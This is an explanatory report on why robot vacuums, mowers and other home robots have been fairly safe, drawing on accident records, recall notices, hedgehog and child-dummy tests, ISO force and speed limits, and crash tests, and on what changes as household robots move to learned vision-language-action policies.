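# Why home robots were safe, and what changes when they run on learned policies

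## Why were robots in homes thought safe?

A home robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves around or handles objects in a household without constant human control. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are familiar examples. Home robots are a type of service robot, which is a robot that works for people outside manufacturing. Service robots also include the carts that carry meals to restaurant tables.

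Most robots in use are industrial. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts their number at around 5 million, typically machines that repeat one job, such as spray-painting cars. An industrial robot can be strong enough to kill. *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド* (2026), a guide to evaluating robot safety from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists the case of a robot at a produce distribution centre that misclassified a man as a box and crushed him to death. Factories manage this danger mainly by keeping people away from the robots. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), the arm works behind a fence, its operators take training courses and follow strict protocols, and the surroundings are designed for the machine rather than for people. Robots built to work among people have none of these protections, and their users may be children or frail adults with very little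 preparation.

A home has no fence around the robot and no trained operator, so people's safety depended on the machine and its job. Most of the protection came from low power, explicit programming and routine tasks. Low power means limits on mass, speed, force and energy, so that the robot's own contact with a person stays mild. Explicit programming means that engineers wrote the behaviour as rules and control laws, which they could read and test to predict what the machine would do. Routine tasks are those the maker fixes in advance, so engineers can list the hazards before the product goes on sale.

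These three factors summarise observations that different authors made separately. On power, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the technical report on Google DeepMind's robot models, says the field has historically focused on keeping robots clear of obstacles, inside their workspace and within safe limits of contact force. On programming, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, contrast machines whose actions follow directly from a sensor reading (obstacle on the left, so move right) with machines that learn from experience, whose behaviour even the designer cannot predict with certainty. On routine, the robotics researcher Alexander Robey explains in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that earlier robots could often shut down at preset limits because engineers could foresee most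 of the risks. Fisher and colleagues come closest to covering all three factors, in a case study of the robot vacuum cleaner.

### Hazard, risk and the order of measures

Safety engineers keep apart two words that everyday speech mixes. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a spinning blade or a pan of hot oil. Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. Fisher and colleagues, discussing IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, define it as the likelihood of a malfunction multiplied by its possible consequences. For a hazard *i* with likelihood *p* and severity *s*, that gives

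risk(*i*) = *p*(*i*) × *s*(*i*)

and the total for a product is the sum over every hazard that somebody thought to list. Assessors usually rate hazards one at a time and do not literally add them up, but the sum makes it plain where each factor acts. Low power holds *s* down. Explicit programming lets an engineer work out *p*, since the conditions under which the machine moves are there in the code. A routine task settles which hazards belong on the list at all, and this may be the contribution that people notice least. A hazard missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated total, however dangerous it is.

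A robot vacuum bumps into chair legs and feet all day, and nobody minds because the bumps do almost no harm. The same error rate would be intolerable in a stronger machine. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day.

Roboticists also define safety formally. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot as physically safe if *x*(*t*), the physical state of the robot and its environment at time *t*, never enters *F*, the set of unsafe states. Decades of work in control theory and motion planning start from this definition. The methods give strong assurances when someone can specify *F*, as an engineer usually can for a machine with one job on one floor.

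After listing the hazards, the designer deals with them in the order set by ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery safety. Japan AISI gives that order as measures in the design itself, then safeguards, then information for the user, such as warnings. A designer who can remove a hazard does so, for instance by choosing a motor too weak to hurt anyone. If the hazard has to stay, as with a mower's blade, the designer adds a guard or a sensor that stops the blade when someone lifts the machine.

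The steps come in this order because each one depends on more things going right than the one before. A weak motor stays weak even if the software crashes. A sensor protects people only while it works, and a label only if somebody reads and remembers it. According to Fisher and colleagues' summary, ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots (which include mobile servant robots), covers the same steps: inherently safe design, protective measures, and information for use.

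### The robot vacuum cleaner

The robot vacuum has all three protections. Electrolux announced one of the earliest, the Trilobite, in late 2001. The New Atlantis described it as a red disc about fourteen inches across that weighed eleven pounds (5 kg) and navigated by ultrasound. A disc that light, rolling along the floor, can knock someone's ankle but can do little other harm by contact.

A robot vacuum's program can be summarised in a few lines. In Fisher and colleagues' account, the machine must keep below a maximum speed, turn when it meets an obstacle, stay inside its boundary and stop if it detects any fault. Many models wander at random, turn on contact and follow an infrared beam back to the charger when the battery runs low. The vacuum responds to a jam or an overheating motor in the same way, by switching off. This puts it in what engineers call a safe state, a condition that a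 machine can enter after a fault without causing harm. A vacuum with its motors off just sits on the floor. Switching off would be a much worse rule for a robot holding a pan of hot oil.

Fisher and colleagues rate the vacuum's potential harm as "none" and a home assistant robot's as "medium". They expect both machines to have a high level of autonomy, so human supervision does not explain the difference. In their comparison, the two differ in the range of their jobs and the complexity of their decisions. The vacuum is low on both, while the assistant is high on range and very high on complexity.

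"None" is a generous grade, though. The paper describes one way to get hurt, stumbling over a vacuum that has stopped in an unexpected place, but sets it aside by assuming that people in the home can see the robot and avoid it. That assumption suits a healthy adult better than a toddler or someone with poor eyesight. The grade is also an illustrative judgement, not one based on injury counts. The paper also stretches its simple class to include the robot mower, which follows rules and does one job but has a blade that can injure someone even when the mower moves slowly.

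Owners also help keep home robots safe. Ayonga Hereid, a roboticist at Ohio State University, points out in Ohio State News' *Why household robot servants are so hard to build* that people with robot vacuums know to clear cables and small furniture off the floor first. They are arranging the room around the machine, as factories do, and this works because the vacuum needs so little of the room.

Home robots were safe partly because of good design and partly because of what they could not do. Hereid attributes the absence of household servants to the difficulty of handling soft, fragile or irregular objects. Contact with such objects is hard to model and harder to control, so makers built special-purpose machines that avoided the problem. Marc Raibert, chairman of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, instead cited safety in an article by Branna (2021), saying that a more complicated robot close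 to a person raises more concerns. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different expectations. If safety concerns held makers back, they would presumably wait for a solution before selling anything more ambitious. If the obstacle was what robots could do, more ambitious ones will arrive when they work well enough to sell, whether or not anyone has replaced the protections that the simple ones had.

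The factors were also linked. According to *各分野別のAIロボティクス実装ロードマップ* (2026), a roadmap from a council of Japanese ministries (AIロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議), conventionally programmed robots have assured precision and speed when they do simple work in a restricted use, but complex work takes elaborate engineering for each case. So a programmed robot was predictable partly because its job was narrow, and a maker who widens the job also makes the robot harder to program.

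### From a request to a motion

A modular robot that carries a drink to someone on the sofa relies on a chain of separate parts, roughly as described in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Perception uses camera images and other sensor data to estimate what is where, including the cup, table, dog and person. A state representation stores the relevant facts, including facts about the robot itself. A planner proposes steps, such as grasping the cup, driving to the sofa and handing the cup over. Motion planning and control turn each step into a path and motor commands. As the robot moves, its sensors register what has changed, and the loop repeats. Engineers once built every layer by hand, including the feedback rules that correct a motor when it drifts off target, according to the glossary in *open questions in physical ai safety*.

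A learned policy is a neural network that engineers train on data to turn observations and instructions into robot actions. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a learned policy that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movement commands. Given a picture of the room and the instruction "bring me the drink", a VLA generates these commands without hand-written rules for cups or sofas. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, treats the household as a representative setting for VLAs and highlights the π0 and π0.5 models, which target messy real-world rooms such as kitchens and bedrooms.

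A robot can be partly modular and partly learned, because a learned model can fill one layer of the chain and leave the others unchanged. For instance, a robot might use a language model to choose among skills that engineers programmed, or a learned vision system above a conventional controller. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a new nonprofit, nonetheless describes a general shift from the modular chain to large models that take plain-language requests like "tidy the kitchen". It also notes that the older literature on robot safety deals almost exclusively with narrow tasks, where safety has a clear definition, such as not hitting anyone who walks into a factory robot's workspace.

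Makers have a commercial reason to give up the narrow task, because tightly limiting how and where a domestic humanoid is used would make it safer but remove most of the reason to buy it. Designers of industrial robots can usually limit the task, the workspace and the people present, while a domestic humanoid must routinely cope with visitors, pets, clutter and children, according to an interview in Robotics Center's *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026).

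### How near home use is in late 2026

Shipments of humanoid robots, which have a head, two arms and usually two legs, are growing quickly from a small base. Rachman and colleagues report about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. That projection looks high. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* gives Counterpoint Research's counts of about 16,000 for the third quarter and just over 38,000 for the first three quarters combined. To reach the projection, shipments in the last quarter would have to be nearly three times those in the third, though the two forecasters may count different machines. Most of the third-quarter growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues rather than homes.

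Several makers still want to put humanoids in homes, and The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) names the home as a possible first destination. The Physical AI Safety Institute counts at least two companies that promised to ship units to homes during 2026. The company 1X sells its humanoid, NEO, for $20,000. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an industry newsletter, reports that Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, is taking refundable $200 deposits on a two-legged robot called Voxel, which has a projected price of $20,000. It adds that US deliveries are planned for 2028 or later and that a major hardware redesign is still to come. *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut* (Poultney, 2026) reported in late November that the Chinese carmaker expects its Iron humanoid to be in homes within one to two years. Tesla has begun making production-quality units of its Optimus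 humanoid in California.

These machines are heavy. The Unitree H2, a humanoid with a list price of $29,900, is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 70 kg, fourteen times as much as the Trilobite.

It is harder to establish how well such robots do chores unaided, because most of the numbers come from their makers. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a result from Figure AI, one of the best-funded humanoid companies, which reports that its robot completed the whole task in 56% of attempts across 30 homes that were new to it. The company ran the test itself and counted any attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure. The other 44% therefore includes both harmless fumbles and any attempts in which someone had to step in to prevent harm, and the split between the two matters more for safety than the overall success rate.

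1X provides NEO buyers with remote supervision by a company expert for chores the robot cannot yet do alone. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an MIT Technology Review assessment that found NEO still needs a remote operator for most tasks. Makers of consumer humanoids have not disclosed their shipments, so nobody outside the companies knows how many have reached homes. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life in five to ten years but would have said "Probably not in my lifetime" three years ago.

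## How safe were earlier home and service robots in practice?

If low power, explicit programming and routine tasks protected people, accidents with home robots should be rare and mild. No common register of such accidents exists, so the evidence comes from news reports, recall notices, consumer tests and careful research on robot mowers and hedgehogs. For robot vacuums, the evidence mostly supports the claim when it comes to contact with people, but it supports the claim much less for robot mowers. Several of the worst losses came from hazards that the three factors did not address.

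### Robot vacuums

The best-known injury from a robot vacuum happened on 3 January 2015 in Changwon, South Korea. A 52-year-old woman was asleep on her floor when the machine sucked in her hair, and the pain woke her. According to TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015), she could not free herself and called the fire department, and two paramedics freed her hair from the nozzle. She lost several strands but escaped serious injury. The Register's *Robot vacuum cleaner EATS WOMAN* (2015) adds that she had apparently forgotten the machine's schedule, and that nothing suggested it had deviated from its programming.

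So the program worked, and the outcome was mild, as expected at low power. The weak point was presumably the list of hazards. A vacuum designed for floors with chair legs and feet on them will eventually run into someone's head in a country where many people sit and sleep on the floor.

News outlets in South Africa, Britain and Ireland covered the story, including The Irish Times in *South Korean woman's hair 'eaten' by robot vacuum cleaner*. A few lost strands of hair would hardly have made news that far away if robot vacuums regularly broke bones. This is weak evidence that serious contact injuries are rare, but there is little better evidence.

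A far costlier accident happened in Kailua, Hawaii, while nobody was home. A robot vacuum knocked a heat gun to the floor, which switched the tool on and started a fire. The fire did an estimated $700,000 in damage to the house and $60,000 to its contents, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *HFD says Kailua home fire accidental, linked to robot vacuum*.

All three factors were present in the Kailua fire. The vacuum was weak, it was doing its one job, and nothing in the fire department's finding indicates a programming fault. But low power limits only what a robot's body can do to the things it touches, and here the heat came from a heat gun. To design a vacuum that would have prevented the fire, an engineer would have had to anticipate a heat gun lying where a nudge could make it fall.

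### Battery fires

Robots also carry lithium-ion batteries, which can burn whether or not the robot is moving. In January 2024, a helicopter took a 20-year-old man to hospital after a house fire in Miami Gardens, Florida. His grandfather blamed the battery of the family's robot vacuum, but Local 10 News' *1 airlifted to hospital after robotic vacuum cleaner catches fire* (2024) reported that the fire service could not yet confirm the cause.

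Recall notices give firmer numbers. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has announced several recalls of pool-cleaning robots. CPSC's *Aiper Elite Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* covers about 22,000 machines, and its *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* (2025) covers about 32,660. 93Q Country's *Recall alert* lists 17 reports of the Elite Pro overheating and one minor burn to a fingertip. That is fewer than one report per thousand machines, though owners do not report every fault.

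Even these small counts are hard to interpret, as the recall of two Husqvarna robot mower models shows. CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard (Recall Alert)* (2022) lists about 1,400 machines and five reports of overheating, including two fires, with no injuries. Martin's *Product recall*, an article for the British consumer group Which?, counts five fires. If both describe the same five incidents worldwide, dividing them by the 1,400 machines sold in America would exaggerate the rate.

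The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) traced the Husqvarna fault to the way the mowers charged their batteries. Husqvarna could therefore fix much of the problem with a software update, and it gave new batteries to owners whose mowers had exceeded 1,200 charging cycles. This modestly favours explicit programming, because engineers could find the rule responsible and change it, even though the programming had not prevented the fault.

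Battery fires are largely a problem of lithium-ion products in general, rather than of robots. CPSC's *Rowenta Recalls Cordless Vacuum Cleaners Due to Risk of Serious Injury* (2026) concerns the same hazard in a vacuum pushed by hand. NITE, Japan's product-safety institute, counted 2,140 accidents with lithium-ion products from 2021 to 2025 in *『夏バテ(夏のバッテリー)』にご注意を* (2026), and power banks caused the most. A robot may add to the risk because it drives itself to the charger, often while everyone is out or asleep.

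### Heavier robots outside the home

The closest thing to a test of the premise on a robot without low power was an incident at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, in July 2016. A Knightscope K5, a security robot that patrolled a preset route, knocked down a 16-month-old boy and ran over him, according to Farber (2016) in *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*. The robot stood five feet tall and weighed 300 pounds (136 kg), about 27 times as much as the Trilobite vacuum. IBTimes UK's *Security robot floors toddler at US shopping mall* reported that the boy had bruises and scratches to his foot.

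The boy's mother and Knightscope gave different accounts of the collision. She said that the robot hit his head and he fell face down, and IBTimes UK reported that the robot kept driving. Knightscope, drawing on the robot's sensor data, said that the K5 veered left to avoid the boy, who then ran backwards into its front quarter (statement reproduced in Solar Echoes' *Robot Violates Asimov's First Law (part 4/5)*, 2016). Two years later, *Robot Hazards* (Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues, 2018) still described the reasons for the collision as unknown.

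By the parents' account, the robot failed to detect the child and didn't stop after hitting him, while Knightscope's account implies that the avoidance rule worked as written but the robot hit him anyway because he changed direction. In either case, the K5 was explicitly programmed and doing a routine task, and it still hit him. A five-kilogram robot making the same mistake would probably have injured him less.

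Knightscope also said that its robots had driven over 25,000 miles without a similar incident. At a walking pace of three miles an hour, a single robot would cover that distance in about 8,300 hours, or just under a year of round-the-clock patrol, so the record is weak evidence that such collisions are rare. IBTimes UK also mentioned an allegation that the robot had hurt another child at the same centre days earlier, which would undermine Knightscope's statement if true.

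Surgical robots have been linked to many more deaths and injuries. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues cite a study that found at least 144 deaths and more than 1,000 injuries related to robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013. The events included uncontrolled movements, electrical sparks and burnt tissue. The robot doesn't cause every death that occurs during robotic surgery, so the total is weak evidence of the machines' error rate. But it does show that a small motor offers little protection when the instrument is already inside the patient.

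### The robot mower

A robot mower is explicitly programmed and does a routine task, but its blade is dangerous even at low speed. Its makers could not eliminate this hazard through design, so they had to reduce it and then add safeguards.

Robot mowers reduce risk mainly through the design of the blade. Many models have small pivoting blades that fold into a protective frame when they hit something harder than grass, whereas a fixed blade stays exposed. Safeguards add a second layer of protection. The mower turns away when it senses a collision, and a lift or tilt sensor stops the blades if the mower rides up over an obstacle. Finally, owners are given instructions, such as to keep an eye on the mower when children are nearby.

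*Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2021) tested how well these measures work together. The researchers ran 18 mower models at dead hedgehogs from Danish rescue centres. They tested each mower on one animal from each of four weight classes, in three positions, for a total of 216 tests. They graded the damage, from a light nudge to cuts, amputated legs and, in one case, partial decapitation.

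No mower avoided a hedgehog without touching it first, not even those with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. None detected the smallest animals, those under 200 grams, though some were small enough to pass beneath the blades unharmed. Results with larger animals varied greatly by model. Some mowers bumped the hedgehog and turned away every time. Others drove over it, and the outcome then depended on whether the lift sensor stopped the blades soon enough.

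Pivoting blades made the clearest difference, causing far fewer injuries than fixed ones (*p* < 0.0001). That p-value somewhat overstates the certainty, because the 216 tests used only 18 machines, five of them with fixed blades, and tests on the same machine are not independent. Rasmussen and colleagues also note that fixed blades need more powerful machinery, which seemed to make those mowers less sensitive to collisions. Still, the result fits the logic of ISO 12100, since a folding blade can still protect an animal that no sensor has detected.

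Sensors can also wear out. The Honda Miimo lawn mower detected obstacles by bumping into them. OPSS's recall notice, *Honda Miimo Robotic Lawn Mower*, reports that repeated contact can make the collision sensor's mounting shaft stick, so that the mower no longer detects obstacles. OPSS rated the risk as serious.

The most useful evidence on child safety comes from Stiftung Warentest, Germany's main consumer-testing organisation. The Star (2018) reported that in its 2018 test all eight robot mowers recognised a standing child as an obstacle, but two did not stop for a crawling one and rode over the dummy feet. Four years later the testers used a model of a child's foot and, in place of a child's arm, a wooden stick four centimetres thick and 55 centimetres long. *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation «Stiftung Warentest»* (Jungfer, 2022) reported that every mower stopped its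 blades in time for the foot, but almost every one cut the stick.

The difference between foot and arm matters because the European safety standard for these mowers includes a test for children's feet, and a small child on a lawn is as likely to put out a hand as a foot. *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"* (Jungfer, 2024) reports that seven of the eight models in the 2024 round met that standard, but Stiftung Warentest marked all eight down on safety under its own stricter criteria. So even for a machine that does one job on one lawn, meeting the standard did not mean that every obvious hazard had been dealt with.

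It is unclear how often robot mowers injure children. The Star's *Robot lawn mowers can rip hedgehogs to shreds, endanger ecosystems* (2020) mentions toddlers' fingers in the blades but gives no specific case. Hospitals have published figures on lawnmower injuries in general, but these mostly involve ride-on mowers. *Lawnmowers cause children serious injuries of the extremities requiring surgical treatment* (Koskimäki and Sinikumpu, 2026) describes ten children who needed surgery at a Finnish hospital between 2009 and 2023. Ride-on mowers caused eight of the ten accidents, and seven of the children needed amputations. Ride-on mowers were also the most common cause of injury among the 142 patients in Pediatrics Nationwide's *Lawnmower Injuries in Children Are Limb-Threatening and Avoidable* (2021).

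A robot mower may well be safer for children than the ride-on machine it replaces. These series do not show whether it is, because they do not compare injuries with the number of mowers of each kind or the hours they run. A robot mower also runs for many more hours than a person would mow, and there may be no adult nearby.

More injuries are recorded for hedgehogs, but the link to robot mowers is indirect. *Forschung zu Igel-Schnittverletzungen durch Mähroboter entdeckt erhebliches, aber lösbares Tier- und Artenschutzproblem* (2024), from the German wildlife institute Leibniz-IZW, describes 370 hedgehogs with cuts from electric garden tools, found between June 2022 and September 2023. Of these, 47% died or had to be put down. In most cases nobody saw which tool caused the cuts, so the institute inferred the role of robot mowers from the timing. The injuries were spread evenly over the week,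 and robot mowers are the only such tools that Germans may legally use on Sundays.

That argument is suggestive at best, because at least 60% of the animals had been lying injured for days or even weeks before anyone found them, which would blur any weekly pattern. The mowers are still a plausible cause. They often run at night, when hedgehogs are active, and a hedgehog tends to stay put when it is in danger. The collision tests show that a mower can injure a hedgehog that doesn't move away.

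Newer mowers are getting better at avoiding animals. *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a motion by the Greens in the German parliament, acknowledges substantial progress in recent tests, especially in models that combine cameras with laser sensors. It still calls for a ban on night-time mowing, which cities including Cologne and Munich have already imposed. It also calls for makers to build the ban into the software, since councils cannot check every garden, and for a standard hedgehog test as a condition of sale by 2030. A night-time ban barely inconveniences owners, because a mower can do its whole job by day.

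### How far the numbers go

Calculating an injury rate requires a count of injuries and a count of machines in use, and both are poor for home robots. Sales figures are the closest substitute for the number in use. Ebner and colleagues report that 110,000 robot mowers were sold from January to April 2025, 45% more than in the same months of 2024, but this figure doesn't include mowers already in gardens or show how long each one runs.

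Injury counts depend heavily on who is counting, even in factories, where employers have duties to report. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues cite US safety officials for at least 33 deaths and injuries from industrial robots over thirty years, roughly one a year, and a study that put the figure for Germany alone at more than 100 accidents a year. The American figure must have missed most of the minor accidents, and probably some serious ones, since German robots were surely not a hundred times as dangerous.

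Under-reporting is probably worse in homes, since someone bruised by a vacuum has no reason to file a report. But mild injuries are more likely to go unreported than grave ones, so the absence of known deaths from robot vacuums hitting people is still some evidence of their safety. That evidence doesn't apply to a 70 kg humanoid. Very few people have lived with a strong robot, so a record free of serious injuries to date would be compatible with either a low or quite a high underlying rate.

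## How does low power limit injury, and when does it fail to?

Accident records are too sparse to show how strong a home robot can safely be, so the evidence comes from mechanics, studies of pain, and laboratory collisions with dummies, volunteers and pig tissue. This evidence gives good reason to think low power limits injury when a blunt robot bumps into an adult who is free to move away, but much less reason when the robot traps someone, holds something sharp or hits a child.

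### What makes a contact harmful

A moving robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 5 kg vacuum rolling at 0.3 metres per second (m/s) has about 0.2 joules (J). The 136 kg security robot that knocked down a toddler in California would have had about 115 J at a walking pace of 1.3 m/s, roughly 500 times as much.

The boy still escaped with bruises and scratches. One likely reason is that he was free to move, so the robot pushed him along and only a small part of its energy went into compressing his body. A child standing against a wall would have absorbed far more of that energy. Engineers call it clamping when contact traps a body part like this.

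Compressed tissue pushes back like a spring, so the force grows as the robot presses deeper, until it causes pain and eventually damage. The contact area also matters, because pressure is force divided by area. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain that the same energy causes sharp pain when it comes from a needle but little or none when it comes from a foam ball.

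### From one rule to a limit for each body part

In 2006, the industrial standard ISO 10218-1 required a robot working beside people to stay within at least one of three limits: a tool speed of 0.25 m/s, a dynamic power of 80 watts, or a static force of 150 newtons (N). Dynamic power is the rate at which the moving robot can deliver energy, and 150 N is roughly the weight of a 15 kg load.

In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) argued that the rule was far too strict for blunt contact and had no basis in biomechanics. All three worked at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which builds lightweight robot arms. They thought the rule was meant to keep robots slow enough for people to dodge. Its speed limit of 0.25 m/s was cautious, since a dropped object reaches that speed after falling just 3 mm. But the rule was also too lax in some cases, because a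 robot had to meet only one of its limits. A two-tonne robot could comply by moving slowly and still crush someone against a wall.

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, set force and pressure limits for each region of the body. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO carried these limits over unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025. The table below gives some of the force limits and stiffness values from *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. The last column gives the energy the tissue has absorbed when the force reaches the sustained limit, calculated from that limit and the stiffness.

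| Body region | Sustained force limit | Limit for a brief impact | Stiffness | Energy at the sustained limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | no increase | 75 N/mm | 0.03 J |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | no increase | 150 N/mm | 0.06 J |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.13 J |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 0.39 J |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 0.61 J |

The chest can take about fourteen times as much energy as the face, because it is softer and has a higher force limit. For most of the body, the limits double when contact lasts less than half a second, since tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one.

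The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below it. A robot that stays within these limits can still hurt people. The safety argument is that pain begins well before injury, so a contact that barely hurts should do no damage.

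The force limits have a weaker basis. DGUV's researchers drew them from 180 publications and set them below the level of minor injury. In a later report, DGUV acknowledges that nobody had verified these limits in experiments on people. The Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, has since calculated new limits from impact and pinching tests on more than 100 people. According to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, work on a successor standard, ISO 15066-1, began in June 2025.

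### How fast may the robot move?

A force limit is of little use to an engineer who has to choose a speed, so ISO/TS 15066 converts one into the other. The calculation treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them:

- *M* is the robot's effective mass, the share of its mass that takes part in the collision.
- *m* is the effective mass of the body part.
- *k* is the stiffness of the tissue.
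- *F* is the highest permitted force.
- *v* is the robot's speed relative to the person just before contact.

As the tissue compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. Compression peaks when both move at the same speed, *w*. Momentum stays the same throughout, so

*Mv* = (*M* + *m*)*w*

At that moment the two masses have less kinetic energy than the robot had at the start, and the difference has gone into the tissue:

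½*Mv*² − ½(*M* + *m*)*w*² = ½*μv*², where *μ* = *Mm* / (*M* + *m*)

The quantity *μ* is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* stores energy *F*²/2*k*. The highest permitted speed is the one at which the tissue absorbs exactly that much energy:

*F*²/2*k* = ½*μv*², which gives *v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts, plus whatever it carries, so a 14 kg arm carrying nothing counts as 7 kg. For a brief impact on someone's chest, *F* is 280 N and *k* is 25,000 N/m, so the tissue is allowed to absorb up to 1.6 J. If 40 kg of the person's upper body moves with the chest, the reduced mass is about 6 kg and the permitted speed is 0.73 m/s. The 40 kg assumption has little effect because the arm is so much lighter, and any figure from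 20 to 60 kg gives a speed between 0.71 and 0.78 m/s.

The robot's load matters more. DLR's 14 kg arm can carry roughly its own weight. With a full load, its effective mass rises to 21 kg and the permitted speed falls to 0.48 m/s. If the person has their back to a wall, the chest cannot move away, so *m* can be treated as infinite and *μ* equals the robot's effective mass. The contact may also be prolonged, so the sustained limit of 140 N applies. The permitted speed is then 0.33 m/s for the empty arm and 0.19 m/s for the loaded one, below the old limit of 0.25 m/s.

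Zanella and colleagues recommend correcting the formula for the clamped case, because ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force for sustained contact but doesn't change the masses. They also warn that half the moving mass is a rough estimate of the robot's effective mass. The estimate is often too cautious, but in some postures the effective mass is higher and the formula permits too high a speed.

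A small contact area lowers the safe speed much further. The pressure limit at the breastbone is 120 N per square centimetre, or 240 N for a brief impact. A corner with an area of a tenth of a square centimetre may press with only 24 N in a brief impact, so the empty arm would have to slow to about 6 centimetres per second. Padding and rounded edges help by spreading the load, but only until the overall force limit becomes the stricter one.

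### Weak by design or weak by control

DLR's arm can move at more than 2 m/s, so a limit of 0.73 m/s protects people only while the controller, sensors and brakes enforce it. Many other robots that count as low-power also have motors that could do harm, and rely on a control system to prevent it.

ISO 10218-1:2025 also defines Class I, a class of robots that are weak by construction. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists three conditions for it. The moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, the tool cannot exceed 0.25 m/s, and the arm cannot press with more than 50 N. The robot must meet all three at its maximum capability, without help from any safety function, whereas the 2006 rule required only one. A force of 50 N is below the force limit for every body region. Even on half a square centimetre, it produces a pressure of 100 N/cm², just under the lowest pressure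 limit of 110 N/cm².

In return, the standard accepts simpler safety electronics. Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function from *a* to *e*. Class I robots need only grade *b*, while stronger robots generally need grade *d*. This follows the order of measures in ISO 12100, since a robot that cannot press hard depends less on a circuit to stop it.

Few capable home robots could qualify for this class. The 14 kg arm is too heavy, and Ferraro and colleagues expect most mobile robots not to qualify because the mass of a moving base also counts. The class also describes the arm without its tool, so an integrator who adds a dangerous tool needs to add further protection.

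### The crash tests

The margin between the pain limits and serious injury is wide for a person who can move away. Haddadin and colleagues measured it at the crash-test centre of ADAC, the German automobile club. They fitted DLR's 14 kg arm with a 1 kg impactor and drove it into a Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal car crashes, at 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m/s. The dummy's sensors recorded head acceleration, neck load and chest compression.

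Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, sorts such measurements into colour bands, with green for the lowest risk. Every score fell in the lowest quarter of the green band, which is less surprising given that car crash tests usually start at around 10 m/s. The researchers then let the arm hit a volunteer, at up to 2.7 m/s on the chest, abdomen and shoulder and up to 1.5 m/s on the head, and saw no injury. One volunteer is weak evidence, but 2.7 m/s is nearly four times the speed that the formula permits for a chest.

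They also tested three industrial robots, weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg, on a simplified copy of the dummy's head. At speeds up to 2 m/s, impacts from even the heaviest robot stayed far below the thresholds for severe head injury, and the estimated chance of a serious injury was at most about 0.15%. At 3.7 m/s, the heaviest robot scored 246 on the Head Injury Criterion, a measure based on how sharply the head accelerates. In *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger show that a score of 650 corresponds to a 5% risk of serious injury.

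The reduced mass explains why weight mattered so little. As the robot gets heavier, *μ* levels off near the mass of the head. A robot with an effective mass of 17 kg produces 90% of the force that an infinitely heavy one would. Being hit by a very heavy robot at 2 m/s is much like running into a wall at the same speed, which is painful but rarely fatal. Limiting speed therefore protects a free head better than reducing weight does, at least once the robot weighs more than a few kilograms.

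These results are limited partly because they rely on car-crash scores, which separate life-threatening injuries from lesser ones but barely reflect a broken cheekbone. The DLR group cautiously estimated that a heavy robot moving at 0.5 to 1 m/s can break most facial bones. The tests also covered only the first impact. Haddadin and colleagues left secondary impacts, such as a head hitting the floor after a fall, for later research.

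The arm's collision detection made no difference to these blows, because the force peaked and faded within 6 to 10 milliseconds, too quickly for the motors to remove any useful amount of energy. A soft covering did help. So for a hard, free impact, the robot has to be slow or soft before it touches anyone.

### Clamping

A trapped body part can't move away from a heavy robot, so it absorbs more of the robot's energy. Haddadin and colleagues cite a report by the American car workers' union in which most of the recorded robot injuries involved clamping. They couldn't test clamping on volunteers, so they simulated it using measurements from the real robots. In the simulations, each robot moved at 2 m/s and braked as hard as it could after contact.

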